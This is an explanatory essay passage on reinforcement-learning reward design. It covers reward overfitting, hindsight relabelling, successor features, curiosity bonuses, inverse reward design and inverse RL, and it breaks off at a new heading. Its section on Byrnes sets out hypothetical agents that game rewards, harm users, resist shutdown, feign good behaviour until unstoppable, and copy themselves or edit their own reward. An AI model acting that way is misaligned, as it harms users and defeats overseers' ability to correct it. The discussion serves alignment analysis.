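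This test is easier to fail than the formal definition. A participant fails if their final reward does worse with any one of the three algorithms, even if it does better with the other two. The test also doesn't include the first inequality, which requires the final reward to be better in the participant's own setup. Some of the 15 may simply have chosen badly after watching a few noisy training runs. With a stricter measure that averages over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had discarded a clearly better reward.

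The sessions were also short, and an engineer with several months would find some of these mistakes. But that engineer would also do far more tuning in a single setup, on a reward with 14 weights instead of four numbers. We can't tell from the study which effect is stronger. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one domain, and that it has an obvious metric, which many real tasks lack.

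### Unfair comparisons between algorithms

Reward overfitting can also distort research on algorithms. Researchers usually compare algorithms on a benchmark with a reference reward, the hand-written reward that comes with the environment. If somebody tuned that reward with algorithm A, algorithm B may score lower only because the reward doesn't suit it. Booth and colleagues point out that the same applies to ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it helps. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, removing it may lower the score even when the component has no general value. The problem is worse when the reward is also the measure of success, as it often is.

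*Generalizing deep reinforcement learning across cable-driven parallel robot configurations with actuator-level policies* (2026) compares two rewards for a robot that moves its tool with cables. The researchers tuned the coefficients mainly for the first reward, with a conventional learning method, then reused them for the second. The second reward did worse, and they acknowledge that the tuning may be why.

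Meta-World, a widely used set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, shows how much a change of reward can affect published results. At some point its maintainers replaced the original rewards (V1) with new ones (V2), and later papers mixed scores from both. In one task, the V1 reward for success is around 1,200, while V2 rewards stay between 0 and 10. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, retrained several algorithms on both versions. The task metric, the success rate, was the same throughout. These are their results for three algorithms that learn ten tasks at once:

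| Algorithm | Earlier published success rate | Retrained with V1 | Retrained with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

Soft Modularization slightly outperforms MOORE when both use the same reward, although MOORE leads by 17 points in the published figures. MOORE's published figure came from the V2 reward, while Soft Modularization's matches results with the V1 reward. Switching from V1 to V2 raised PaCo's success rate by 47 points but Soft Modularization's by only 13.5, so the apparent advantage of one algorithm over another depends heavily on the reward.

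However, the three algorithms rank in the same order under V1 and V2, so the effect is milder than in Hungry-Thirsty, where the rankings were near-random. For MAML, an algorithm that learns to adapt to new tasks, McLean and colleagues found no statistical difference between the two versions. They suggest that V1 mainly hurts algorithms that have to estimate values for many tasks with very different reward scales. If so, keeping rewards on a similar scale would be a simple fix for part of the problem.

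Booth and colleagues propose writing two versions of the reward. The first defines the task and stays fixed, and researchers use it to judge every algorithm. The second is a training aid that each team can tune for its own algorithm, as it would tune a learning rate. This makes comparisons fairer, as long as each team gets a similar budget for tuning.

### Evidence from larger robots

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, encountered the same problem with a walking humanoid, a far more complex case than a small grid with a four-number reward. They were developing a new algorithm, FastTD3, which stores experience and reuses it. PPO, the usual choice for simulated robots, discards its experience after learning from it.

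PPO learned a natural gait on a simulated Unitree G1 with a walking reward that earlier engineers had probably tuned for PPO. With the same reward, FastTD3 produced abrupt arm movements that ruled out use on a real robot. Strengthening the penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth gait, but with the stronger penalties, PPO learned slowly and the robot walked too slowly to be useful.

This fits Booth and colleagues' definition, since each reward was better in its own setup and neither transferred well to the other. The evidence is a visual judgement of one robot's gait, with no score or list of the changed weights. The FastTD3 researchers also conclude more broadly that an agent's return may not show whether its behaviour is usable. Their speed comparisons used the PPO-tuned reward. That choice if anything favoured PPO, but FastTD3 still trained faster.

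Other work suggests that whether a reward works often depends on the algorithm. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) notes that TD3, the predecessor of FastTD3, does well with dense rewards and fails with sparse ones. But TD3 can succeed with sparse rewards when combined with Hindsight Experience Replay, which treats failed attempts as successes at reaching some other goal.

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, mapped how reward weights and algorithm settings depend on each other for PPO and a simulated moon lander. They varied one setting and one reward weight at a time, with 100 values of each and ten runs for every combination. The best value of one often depended on the other, more strongly for some pairs than for others. They concluded that engineers should tune rewards and settings together. Doing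 so helps an engineer who needs one working robot, but it also ties the reward more closely to its setup.

The best counter-evidence is the fifteen-minute walking recipe that Seo and colleagues published seven months after FastTD3. Its short reward worked with PPO, FastTD3 and a third algorithm, FastSAC, so PPO and FastTD3 don't necessarily need different rewards. The reward's simplicity may have helped, and so may its penalties, which grow during training. But the team also moved some of the tuning from the reward to the algorithms, choosing a discount factor of 0.97 for walking and 0.99 for imitating human movements. PPO still struggled when the robot was pushed hard and often.

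Large-scale simulation may also reduce the need for hints that can overfit. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a sparse reward for success plus a few general terms, with the same weights for every manipulation task. To make success less rare, the robot starts from many different situations in many parallel simulations. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) takes a similar approach, with one reward for all its walking tasks and another for all its manipulation tasks, and concentrates the simulations on tasks the robot is currently learning. Both projects are evidence that a simple reward can still work when the task or terrain changes, but not when the algorithm changes, because both trained with PPO.

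## Which rewards can be reused from task to task?

One reward function can serve many tasks if the task is one of its inputs. In the corridor, the designer can replace "1 for entering cell 6" with "1 for entering cell g" and give the agent the value of g at the start of each episode. To move the goal, the designer changes only g. Researchers call this a goal-conditioned reward. The agent's value estimates need the goal as an input too, so Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a, g).

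The new rule is as sparse as the old one, so being able to reuse it does nothing by itself for efficiency.

### Learning from the wrong goal

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to learn from failed attempts. It gives the example of a hockey player whose shot goes to the right of the net. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player has learned how to hit that spot.

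The method needs an algorithm that stores past steps and can learn from steps taken for another purpose, as Q-learning can. It works like this:

1. The agent pursues a goal g, and the algorithm stores each step together with g and the reward.
2. When the episode ends, the algorithm picks a goal that the agent did reach, such as the place where it stopped.
3. The algorithm stores the same steps again with the new goal and recalculates the rewards.
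4. It updates its value estimates from both copies.

The second copy is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds.

Suppose that each corridor episode lasts four steps. The agent starts in cell 3 with cell 6 as its goal, wanders about and ends in cell 5:

| Step | Move | Reward with the real goal, cell 6 | Reward with the new goal, cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
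| 1 | 3 to 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 to 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 to 5 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose also that the agent's estimates depend only on the direction and distance of the goal, that they start at 0, and that γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 1. The algorithm replays the relabelled copy first, starting from the last step. This gives moving right a value of 1 when the goal is one cell to the right. Replaying step 3 then gives moving right a value of 0.9 when the goal is two cells to the right.

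Next, the algorithm replays the original copy, again from the end. None of these steps earned a reward, but step 3 took the agent from three cells away to two, a position that now has a value of 0.9. Moving right from three cells away therefore gets a value of 0.81. In the next episode, the agent walks straight from cell 3 to cell 6, where it has never been. An agent moving at random would get there within four steps only one time in eight.

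This depends heavily on the assumption about direction and distance. If the agent had kept a separate table entry for every goal, the same episode would have taught it how to reach cell 5 but nothing about cell 6. Neural networks usually fall between these two cases because they tend to give similar outputs for similar goals.

Learning also takes longer when the goal is far away. If the agent starts at cell 30 and the goal is at cell 60, it learns from its early failures only how to reach goals a few cells away. Varying the goal helps, since an agent that can already walk eight cells soon learns to walk nine. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that their agents learned faster with many goals, and they recommend training this way even when only one goal matters. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes the process as an implicit curriculum, in which the relabelled goals start easy and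 gradually approach the real ones.

### From 13 bits to 50

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the method on a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. In each episode of n steps, the agent flips one bit per step and gets a reward of −1 until the row matches a target. Random flipping matches the target in fewer than 1 in 500 episodes with 13 bits and fewer than 1 in 20 trillion with 50. A neural-network Q-learner could solve the task for rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it.

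They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward was 0 when the object was at the target and −1 otherwise. Without relabelling, the learner solved none of the tasks, though a bonus for rarely visited states helped a little with sliding. With relabelling, it solved all three almost perfectly, but for sliding this happened only when the new goals came from later points in the same episode, not just its end.

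The researchers also tried simple dense rewards, based on the object's distance from the target, that would have suited all three tasks. These failed on every task, with or without relabelling. In some runs the agent learned not to touch the box, probably because clumsy pushes in the wrong direction lowered its reward. An expert could perhaps have written a better dense reward. In this case, though, the more general reward was also more efficient once the algorithm could learn from failures.

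The designer still has to decide what counts as a goal, write a test for reaching it, and supply a function that takes any state and finds a goal it satisfies. This was easy for the robot arm, because the goal was a position for the object. For the lifting task, the researchers also started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, though they later found they could drop this if some goals were on the table. On a real robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with small errors added to the observed positions.

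The arm also learns very little from relabelling if it never moves the box, because the new goal is then the place where the box already was. Researchers are still refining the method, for example in *GCHR* (2025).

### Changing the weights instead of the reward

Many tasks are trade-offs that don't fit the form "reach g". For these, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write every reward as a weighted sum, r = w₁φ₁ + … + wₙφₙ. The hand-written walking rewards have the same form, but here the features φ stay fixed and each set of weights w defines a different task. In one example, an agent makes and sells several goods. Its production line hardly changes, but the prices do, and each new set of prices is a new w.

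Since a return is a sum of rewards, the value of an action under a given policy splits up in the same way:

Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ψ₂(s, a) + … + wₙψₙ(s, a)

The successor feature ψᵢ(s, a) is the discounted total of φᵢ that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. It depends on the environment and the policy but not on the weights. Once an agent has learned ψ for a policy, it can therefore calculate how good that policy would be at a new task by multiplying each ψᵢ by the task's weight for φᵢ and adding the results, without taking any steps in the new task.

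Suppose the corridor has food in cell 0 and water in cell 6, and reaching either one ends the episode. The first feature is 1 when the agent reaches the food, and the second is 1 when it reaches the water. The agent has already learned one policy for walking to the food and another for walking to the water. With γ = 0.9, these are its options in cell 2:

| Next move, then policy | Food, ψ₁ | Water, ψ₂ | Value if w = (1, 2) | Value if w = (−1, −1) |
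|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then walk to the food | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| Left, then walk to the water | 0 | 0.59 | 1.18 | −0.59 |
| Right, then walk to the food | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | −0.73 |
| Right, then walk to the water | 0 | 0.73 | 1.46 | −0.73 |

The agent makes the move listed in the row with the highest value, then repeats the calculation in the next cell. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. When water is worth twice as much as food, the agent goes right and keeps going until it reaches the water.

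The last column describes a task in which both ends are harmful. The agent moves left to cell 1, where the best value is −1 for moving left and −0.66 for moving right, so it turns back. It then moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever. This is the best possible behaviour for the task, even though both policies the agent had learned lead straight to a harmful end.

If the estimates are exact, the combined policy is never worse than the best of the old ones. Barreto and colleagues also proved a limit on how far it can fall short of the best possible policy:

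loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ × distance between w and the nearest known task + ε)

Here φₘₐₓ is the largest size of the feature vector and ε is the largest error in the value estimates. The limit shrinks as the new task gets closer to a familiar one, but it is loose. With γ = 0.9 and no errors, changing one weight in the corridor by 0.05 allows a loss of 1, as much as the food was worth.

The experimental results are encouraging despite this limit. In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms containing three kinds of object. The value of each kind changed every 20,000 steps, and each change created a new task, for 250 in all. The average return was more than twice that of an earlier technique for reusing policies, which in turn achieved roughly twice that of ordinary Q-learning. The method also worked when the agent had to learn the features from its first 20 tasks.

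In another experiment, a simulated arm practised reaching four targets and also became better at reaching eight others. This is weaker evidence of generality than it sounds, because the designers had used the distances to all twelve targets as features, and so had already described the eight unpractised tasks.

The designer's main remaining job is therefore to choose the features. For example, no weights on food and water can reward an agent for waiting in cell 4. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees still hold when the features can't express the new task exactly, and that the rewards of earlier tasks can themselves serve as features. The environment also has to stay the same. If somebody locks the door to cell 6, the stored values of ψ are wrong and the agent has to learn them again.

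### Policies without further training

Recent systems learn the features as well. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes a behavioural foundation model as an agent that trains without rewards in one environment. The agent can then produce an approximately optimal policy for many reward functions without further learning or planning. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning.

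Many of these models estimate a successor measure, which is the expected discounted number of visits to each part of the environment under a given policy. Multiplying the visits to each state by its reward and adding up the results gives the policy's value for any reward. A table of all these visits would be far too large for a realistic environment. As *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the models instead approximate each entry as a product of two learned vectors:

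M(s, a, s⁺) ≈ ψ(s, a, z) · φ(s⁺)

where s⁺ is a state the agent may visit later and z identifies one policy in a large family. For a new task, the designer writes a reward function, and the system calculates the reward in a sample of states. Linear regression then finds the weights on the features that best match these rewards, and the weights determine which policy to use.

*BFM-Zero* (2025) applies this approach to humanoid robots. The model trains in a simulator without task rewards and learns from unlabelled recordings of movement. Afterwards a user can give it a reward to maximise, a goal to reach or a movement to copy. The recordings probably reduce the need for "how to walk" terms in a hand-written reward, because training keeps the policies close to recorded motion.

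If such a model works well, an engineer can change a weight and see the new behaviour without another training run. Reward tuning would then involve much less waiting, but the engineer would still have to write the reward and judge the result, and an error in the reward would still produce the wrong behaviour.

The methods also have technical problems. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that biased value estimates can reduce a policy to imitating its training data, and it improved results with more expressive neural networks. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) questions whether successor measures are worth learning. It trains features to predict the next state, adds a constraint that stops them from all becoming alike, and gets results competitive with those of the more complicated methods.

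The standard versions assume that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, which real robots often can't. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extend the methods to agents with incomplete observations. As of 2026, one model can serve many rewards, but only in the environment it trained in. The quality of its policies also depends on its features, and researchers are still working out how to learn them.

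### Rewards that ignore the task

Dyna-Q+ and the worm-eating bird both received a bonus for doing what they had not done recently. A designer can reuse such a bonus in almost any task because it doesn't refer to a goal. One common form is α/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state and α sets the size of the bonus. Another is curiosity, in which the agent learns to predict what it will observe next and receives its prediction error as a reward. The error shrinks as places become familiar, so the agent moves on to new ones.

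In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents that received only a curiosity reward learned to play many Atari games and to get through more than 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. A simulated four-legged "ant" developed a movement similar to walking. The researchers suggest that curiosity worked so well in games partly because designers arrange levels so that players who explore also make progress. In a warehouse or a hospital, exploring may not help with the task. Even in a game, curiosity can lead agents away from the goal, as when two curious agents playing Pong learned to keep rallies going instead of trying to win.

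Curiosity is known to fail when part of the environment is unpredictable. Suppose a television in the corridor shows one of ten pictures at random on each step. The agent's best guess is wrong nine times out of ten, however long it watches. If each wrong guess gives a reward of 1, watching forever has an expected return of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 with γ = 0.9. Visiting the six other cells, each of which surprises the agent once, gives at most 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁵ = 4.7, so the agent does better to stay in front of the television.

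The 2018 study tested this "noisy TV" problem by putting a television in a maze. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to collect the maze's reward consistently. Jürgen Schmidhuber had identified the problem in 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). He proposed rewarding a fall in the prediction error instead of the error itself, because the error never falls when an agent watches the television.

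Later researchers tried other solutions. Pathak and colleagues measured prediction error on features that help to predict the agent's own actions, which should leave out random events the agent can't influence. This fails if the agent has a remote control for the television. In random network distillation, the agent predicts the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network for each state, so it no longer has to predict what happens next. But *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that this bonus still attracted agents to a television they could turn on at any time. The only method tested there that beat PPO with no bonus, by 0.90 to 0.85, adds a memory of past surprises to random network distillation.

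*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats watching the television as reward hacking and suggests using the prediction error as a potential. The agent gains reward when it turns to the television and loses it when it looks away. With γ = 0.9 and an average error of 0.9, each further step of watching gives a reward of −0.09 on average. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to rewarding the agent for learning progress and still calls the general problem open.

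Even a bonus that doesn't depend on the task needs tuning. To test count-based exploration fairly on the robot arm, Andrychowicz and colleagues had to choose the size of the bonus and how finely to divide positions into a grid of countable states. They tried 44 combinations, from 11 bonus sizes and 4 grids.

### Is one simple reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that maximising a single, simple reward in a rich enough environment could produce most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence.

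Silver and colleagues hypothesise that maximising even a simple reward can require many abilities. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, choose where to hide them, remember the places and mislead rivals that might steal them. They expect many other rewards to require a similar range of abilities, so the choice of reward should matter fairly little. Even an agent that got 1 point for every round pebble it collected might have to understand tides, invent tools, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company.

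Their conjecture is about learning. It holds that powerful agents, placed in complex environments, will in practice acquire these abilities by trial and error.

The hypothesis is plausible because it describes an agent that already maximises its reward well. The corridor's sparse reward is also sufficient for such an agent, since the best policy under it is to walk straight to the goal. This doesn't account for the difficulty of learning that policy, as a random walker needs 2,730 steps to find the goal in the longer corridor. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

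The main evidence offered for the conjecture is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 before the end. It discovered openings and strategies that nobody had written into its reward. But board games suit this approach unusually well. A computer can simulate the rules exactly, and every game of Go that AlphaZero played against itself ended with a winner, so each one produced a useful reward. A robot that had to found a company to earn its first reward would have no exact simulator and would go a long time without any reward to learn from.

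Silver and colleagues discuss the objection that a single number carries too little information to learn from. They reply that an agent can create richer signals for itself by estimating values, predicting observations and watching others. Hindsight relabelling partly supports this reply, since it raised the limit from 13 bits to 50 without making the reward denser. However, the algorithm had to know the rule behind the reward to recalculate it for other goals. Silver and colleagues describe the reward as a number that the agent observes, and an agent that observed only that number could not have recalculated it.

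The claim is also compatible with hints. Singh had shown that agents can do better with a reward that differs from the designer's goal, and a footnote in *Reward is enough* allows for an internal reward chosen to serve that goal. A simple goal may therefore be enough even if a person or the agent has to find a more complicated reward for the agent to learn from.

*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a personal blog post, objects that an account centred on reward leaves out how much people learn from others through language. In the 2021 paper's account, other people's words would be part of the environment, and learning to understand them would be one more ability that earns reward. This answers the objection in principle, but an agent that starts with no language could need an enormous amount of experience before it could benefit from what people say.

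### From one reward to a reward for each user

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, criticise training that relies on experts judging an action before anyone has seen its consequences, because the agent then can't discover strategies that the experts undervalue. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens in the world, such as exam results, energy use or a user's report that a cake tasted good.

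They also concede that earlier agents mastered closed problems with precisely defined rewards but not open-ended ones. They acknowledge, too, that a single reward does not seem to be enough for a general-purpose AI that users can steer towards whatever they want.

Their solution is a neural network that turns the user's goal into a reward by selecting and combining grounded signals. For "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep duration and step count. Users would say how satisfied they were, and their feedback would adjust the network over time. As with successor features, many measurements stay available and each task needs its own combination of them. The problem of choosing that combination returns, but a learned system now makes the choice instead of an engineer.

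In his November 2025 talk *The Era of Experience*, Silver (2025) supported the wider programme with AlphaZero; AlphaProof, which learned to prove mathematical theorems; and DiscoRL, which discovered new reinforcement-learning algorithms. AlphaZero and AlphaProof are strong examples of learning from experience, but a computer can check a win or a formal proof automatically, so neither shows that a network can turn "improve my fitness" into a reward that is safe to maximise.

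### Does reward design need a field of its own?

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agrees that future AI may rely heavily on reinforcement learning, but he doesn't think anybody knows how to choose the reward. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

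Byrnes uses the board game Reversi to show how much the choice of reward matters. If a programmer changes the sign of AlphaZero's reward, so that a loss earns +1, the program becomes superb at losing. This is consistent with *Reward is enough*, which says that many rewards could produce similar abilities, since both versions would need to be good at planning. Byrnes is concerned with what the agent would use those abilities for, which a small change in the reward can reverse. The pebble collector illustrates both points, because an agent that could found a company to get more pebbles might not care what happened to anyone in its way.

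"*The Era of Experience* has an unsolved technical alignment problem" (Byrnes, 2025) applies this to the fitness example. An agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for hours of sleep could drug the user. A sufficiently powerful agent could force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off.

Silver and Sutton's plan addresses this by changing the reward when unhappy users give bad feedback. Byrnes replies that engineers already tune rewards by this kind of trial and error. He calls it "a great approach for today" but expects it to fail once an agent can foresee a change to its reward and plan around it, for example by behaving well until nobody can stop it. A penalty for lying has a similar weakness, because in practice it penalises only getting caught.

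He adds that fixing the reward may not be enough. An agent chooses between plans using its learned value estimates, which can be wrong about a plan unlike anything it has tried. The reward corrects the estimates only after the agent has carried out the plan, which may be too late if the agent has copied itself elsewhere or edited its own reward.

The argument depends on agents becoming able to deceive the people who correct them before those people find a better method. Byrnes expects this, but examples like the paint shaker can't show that it will happen. They do show that "the reward will adapt" is an incomplete answer, because it assumes the user can still notice the problem and act on it.

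Readers of Byrnes's call for a new field raised other objections. He had contrasted the week or so a person needs to learn to drive with the 15 years and $5 billion that he estimates engineers have spent on teaching AI to drive. One reader replied that the person already has years of everyday experience and an evolved visual system, and drives on roads designed for people. On this view, a better reward function would explain little of the difference. The objection seems right about how fast people learn, but it doesn't address Byrnes's argument about what agents would aim for. Another reader asked why he thinks the brain works by reinforcement learning at all, and he agreed that this is controversial among neuroscientists.

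Byrnes proposes to study how the brain's own rewards, such as positive rewards for food and negative rewards for pain, lead most people to care about others. He has some hypotheses but says that nobody, including him, has a good plan yet. He also says there may be no reward function that can make an AI care about people in this way.

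## Can the reward be inferred from people instead of tuned?

Byrnes is looking for a reward that nobody yet knows how to write. Most engineers have an easier problem, because somebody on the project can recognise good behaviour, even though they can't put it into numbers. A program can try to infer the reward from something easier for that person to provide, such as a rough first reward, a demonstration or a choice between two video clips.

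### A written reward as evidence

Singh and colleagues looked for the best reward for an agent with limited abilities, while Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, considered the limits of the designer. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes the reward with only dirt and grass in mind, but the robot later comes to lava. Because the reward for crossing lava is arbitrary, the robot may drive straight in.

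Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, and only in the kind of environment she had in mind. The method gives a probability to each possible true reward, on the assumption that Alice probably wrote something that works well where she tested it:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour in the training environment)

The number β describes how good a designer Alice is. If β is 0, she picks a reward at random, and if β is large, she nearly always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each possible reward is the true one, given the reward she wrote.

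Suppose the robot can take a route of four steps or one of six, and each step costs 1. Lava is either harmless or costs a further 10 to cross. Alice could include a lava penalty of 10 in her reward or leave it out, and she leaves it out. With β = 1 and both true rewards equally likely beforehand, the calculation gives:

| Training environment | Chance that Alice omits the penalty if lava is harmless | Chance that she omits it if lava is harmful | Probability that lava is harmful, given that she omitted it |
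|---|---|---|---|
| No lava | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lava on the short route | 0.88 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |

Without lava in the training environment, the robot makes the same four-step trip with or without the penalty, so Alice's choice gives no evidence about whether lava is harmful. With lava on the short route, omitting the penalty would send the robot through it. If lava were harmful, the true return would then be −14 instead of −6, so a competent designer would almost never omit the penalty. In this example, the possible true rewards are the same two that Alice could have written, but *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the two sets can differ.

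The robot still has to act on these probabilities. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that lava is harmful. Training without lava doesn't change this, so the short route has an average return of −5 and the long one −6. A robot that maximises the average therefore crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of plausible rewards and choose the route with the best worst case. The worst case is −14 for the short route and −6 for the long one, so the robot takes the long route. They acknowledge that the same caution would make a robot avoid a pot of gold if its designer had never mentioned gold. They expect that using the probabilities to ask the designer follow-up questions will work better.

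The experiments used random maps. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and each test map was 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava in fewer runs than a robot that followed the written reward literally. The method still helped in a version where the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 raw measurements for each cell. Both robots did worse when the written reward depended on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could label lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make because it had to explain behaviour based on these labels using a reward that was a weighted sum of the raw measurements.

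Another version simulated reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings for every cell during training, but in the test one of them registered lava as the target. The written reward used only one sensor's readings, though a reward based on the other would have worked equally well in training. The cautious robot therefore went to a target that registered as one on both sensors.

Inverse reward design takes almost none of the designer's time, since she only has to record which environments she had in mind. It is computationally demanding, because it has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers. But no people took part in these tests. The researchers picked the written rewards at random or set them by hand, and their model of designers' mistakes is simple.

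Real designers make other mistakes. Many of the experts Booth and colleagues studied, for example, forgot that rewards accumulate. Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works well at least where the designer tested it, so applying it to many of these experts' rewards would give wrong results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

### One reward for each environment

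Engineers usually want one reward that works in several test environments, but a change that fixes the reward in one environment often breaks it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment. The method treats each reward as evidence about a single true reward and combines the evidence by multiplying the probabilities.

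Suppose a robot arm has to keep away from a vase in one room and a person in another. In the room with the vase, the designer can set the weight for the person to any value. That value doesn't affect the arm's path there, so it provides no evidence about the true weight. The designer therefore only has to think about one trade-off at a time.

Ratner and colleagues tested this on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Thirty participants set the reward for moving across five grids with various types of terrain. Another sixty set the reward for a simulated robot arm by weighting its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods, adjusting the weights with sliders to try to reproduce a path the researchers showed them.

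The researchers then measured regret in new environments, which is the return the robot lost under the true reward compared with the best possible path. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51% less time on average and led to 70% less regret. In the grids, the average rating for speed and ease of use rose from 2.35 to 5.49. Part of the improvement could have come from the inference alone, so they also applied it to the single rewards. This reduced the regret from single rewards, but the separate rewards were still better.

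Three follow-up studies in the grids, with 80 participants each, found smaller gains overall: 26% less time and 44% less regret. They also showed when the method helps less:

- **Terrain:** The method did best when each grid contained three or four of the five terrain types. With all five in every grid, the designer had to balance everything at once anyway. With only two, both methods were easy.
- **Number of environments:** It saved a significant amount of time with five grids, but not with three, seven or nine. Regret was lower throughout.
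- **Difficulty of each environment:** If only a narrow range of weights produced the right path in each grid, the reduction in regret was smaller and not statistically significant.

The researchers showed participants the path to aim for, so the studies measured the time it takes to turn a known behaviour into weights, but not the time it takes to decide what good behaviour is. A planner also computed each path, so no agent had to be trained. An engineer who had to train an agent separately for every environment might lose some of the time saved.

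### Rewards from demonstrations

In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates the task, and the program looks for a reward under which the demonstration would be optimal or close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this as a shortcut in their own calculation. They let the robot follow Alice's reward in the training environment, then treat the resulting behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times.

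The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose a person in the seven-cell corridor walks straight from cell 3 to the goal in cell 6. All three rewards below are consistent with this, but they lead to different behaviour if somebody swaps the controls so that "right" moves the agent left:

| Possible reward | Best behaviour with the old controls | Best behaviour with swapped controls |
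|---|---|---|
| 1 for being in cell 6 | Walk to cell 6 | Walk to cell 6 |
| +1 for choosing "right", −1 for "left" | Walk to cell 6 | Walk to cell 0 and push against the wall |
| 0 everywhere | Anything | Anything |

A common version of the method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that a demonstrator's chance of following a path grows exponentially with the path's return. This rules out the reward of 0, under which a demonstrator would wander at random. But it can't rule out every reward for actions, because some set of values for "left" and "right" in each cell will always reproduce the demonstrator's choices exactly.

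Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a learned reward can survive such a change. They call a reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics being considered, where the dynamics are the rules for how actions change the state. They proved that a learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if:

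- the true reward depends only on the state
- the learned reward also depends only on the state
- the learned reward reproduces the optimal policy in the training environment
- the training environment's states are connected in a suitable way, for example because the agent can also stay where it is in any state.

The reward for being in cell 6 meets the second condition, and the reward for choosing "right" doesn't.

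Their algorithm trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from the agent's. The agent gets a high reward for steps that look like the demonstrator's, improves its policy, and supplies new steps for the classifier. The classifier's estimate for a step from s to s′ contains the expression

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g becomes the true reward plus a constant, and h becomes the optimal value function (the ideal potential) plus a constant. The algorithm therefore separates the general part of the reward from the part that only speeds up learning in the old environment, and an engineer can reuse g by itself.

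Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward must depend only on the state to work under all dynamics. As worded, this seems too strong, because by Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem a potential-based hint is safe under any dynamics, even though it depends on the next state. A reward that attaches the hint to the action can fail in a new environment, because the same action may lead to a different state there.

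In the experiments, agents trained with the state-only rewards behaved optimally or nearly optimally after large changes in the environment's dynamics. A method that copied the demonstrator's policy without recovering a reward did as well in the original environment but failed after the dynamics changed. This is good evidence that a learned reward can be more general than a learned policy.

However, the conditions exclude many hand-written rewards. Walking rewards usually penalise abrupt changes of action, which a function of the robot's position and speed can't fully express. Even the unknown constant can matter, because a bonus at every step favours longer episodes. The experiments also don't show how much human time the method would take, because the demonstrators were agents that the researchers had trained with the true reward.

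### Rewards from comparisons

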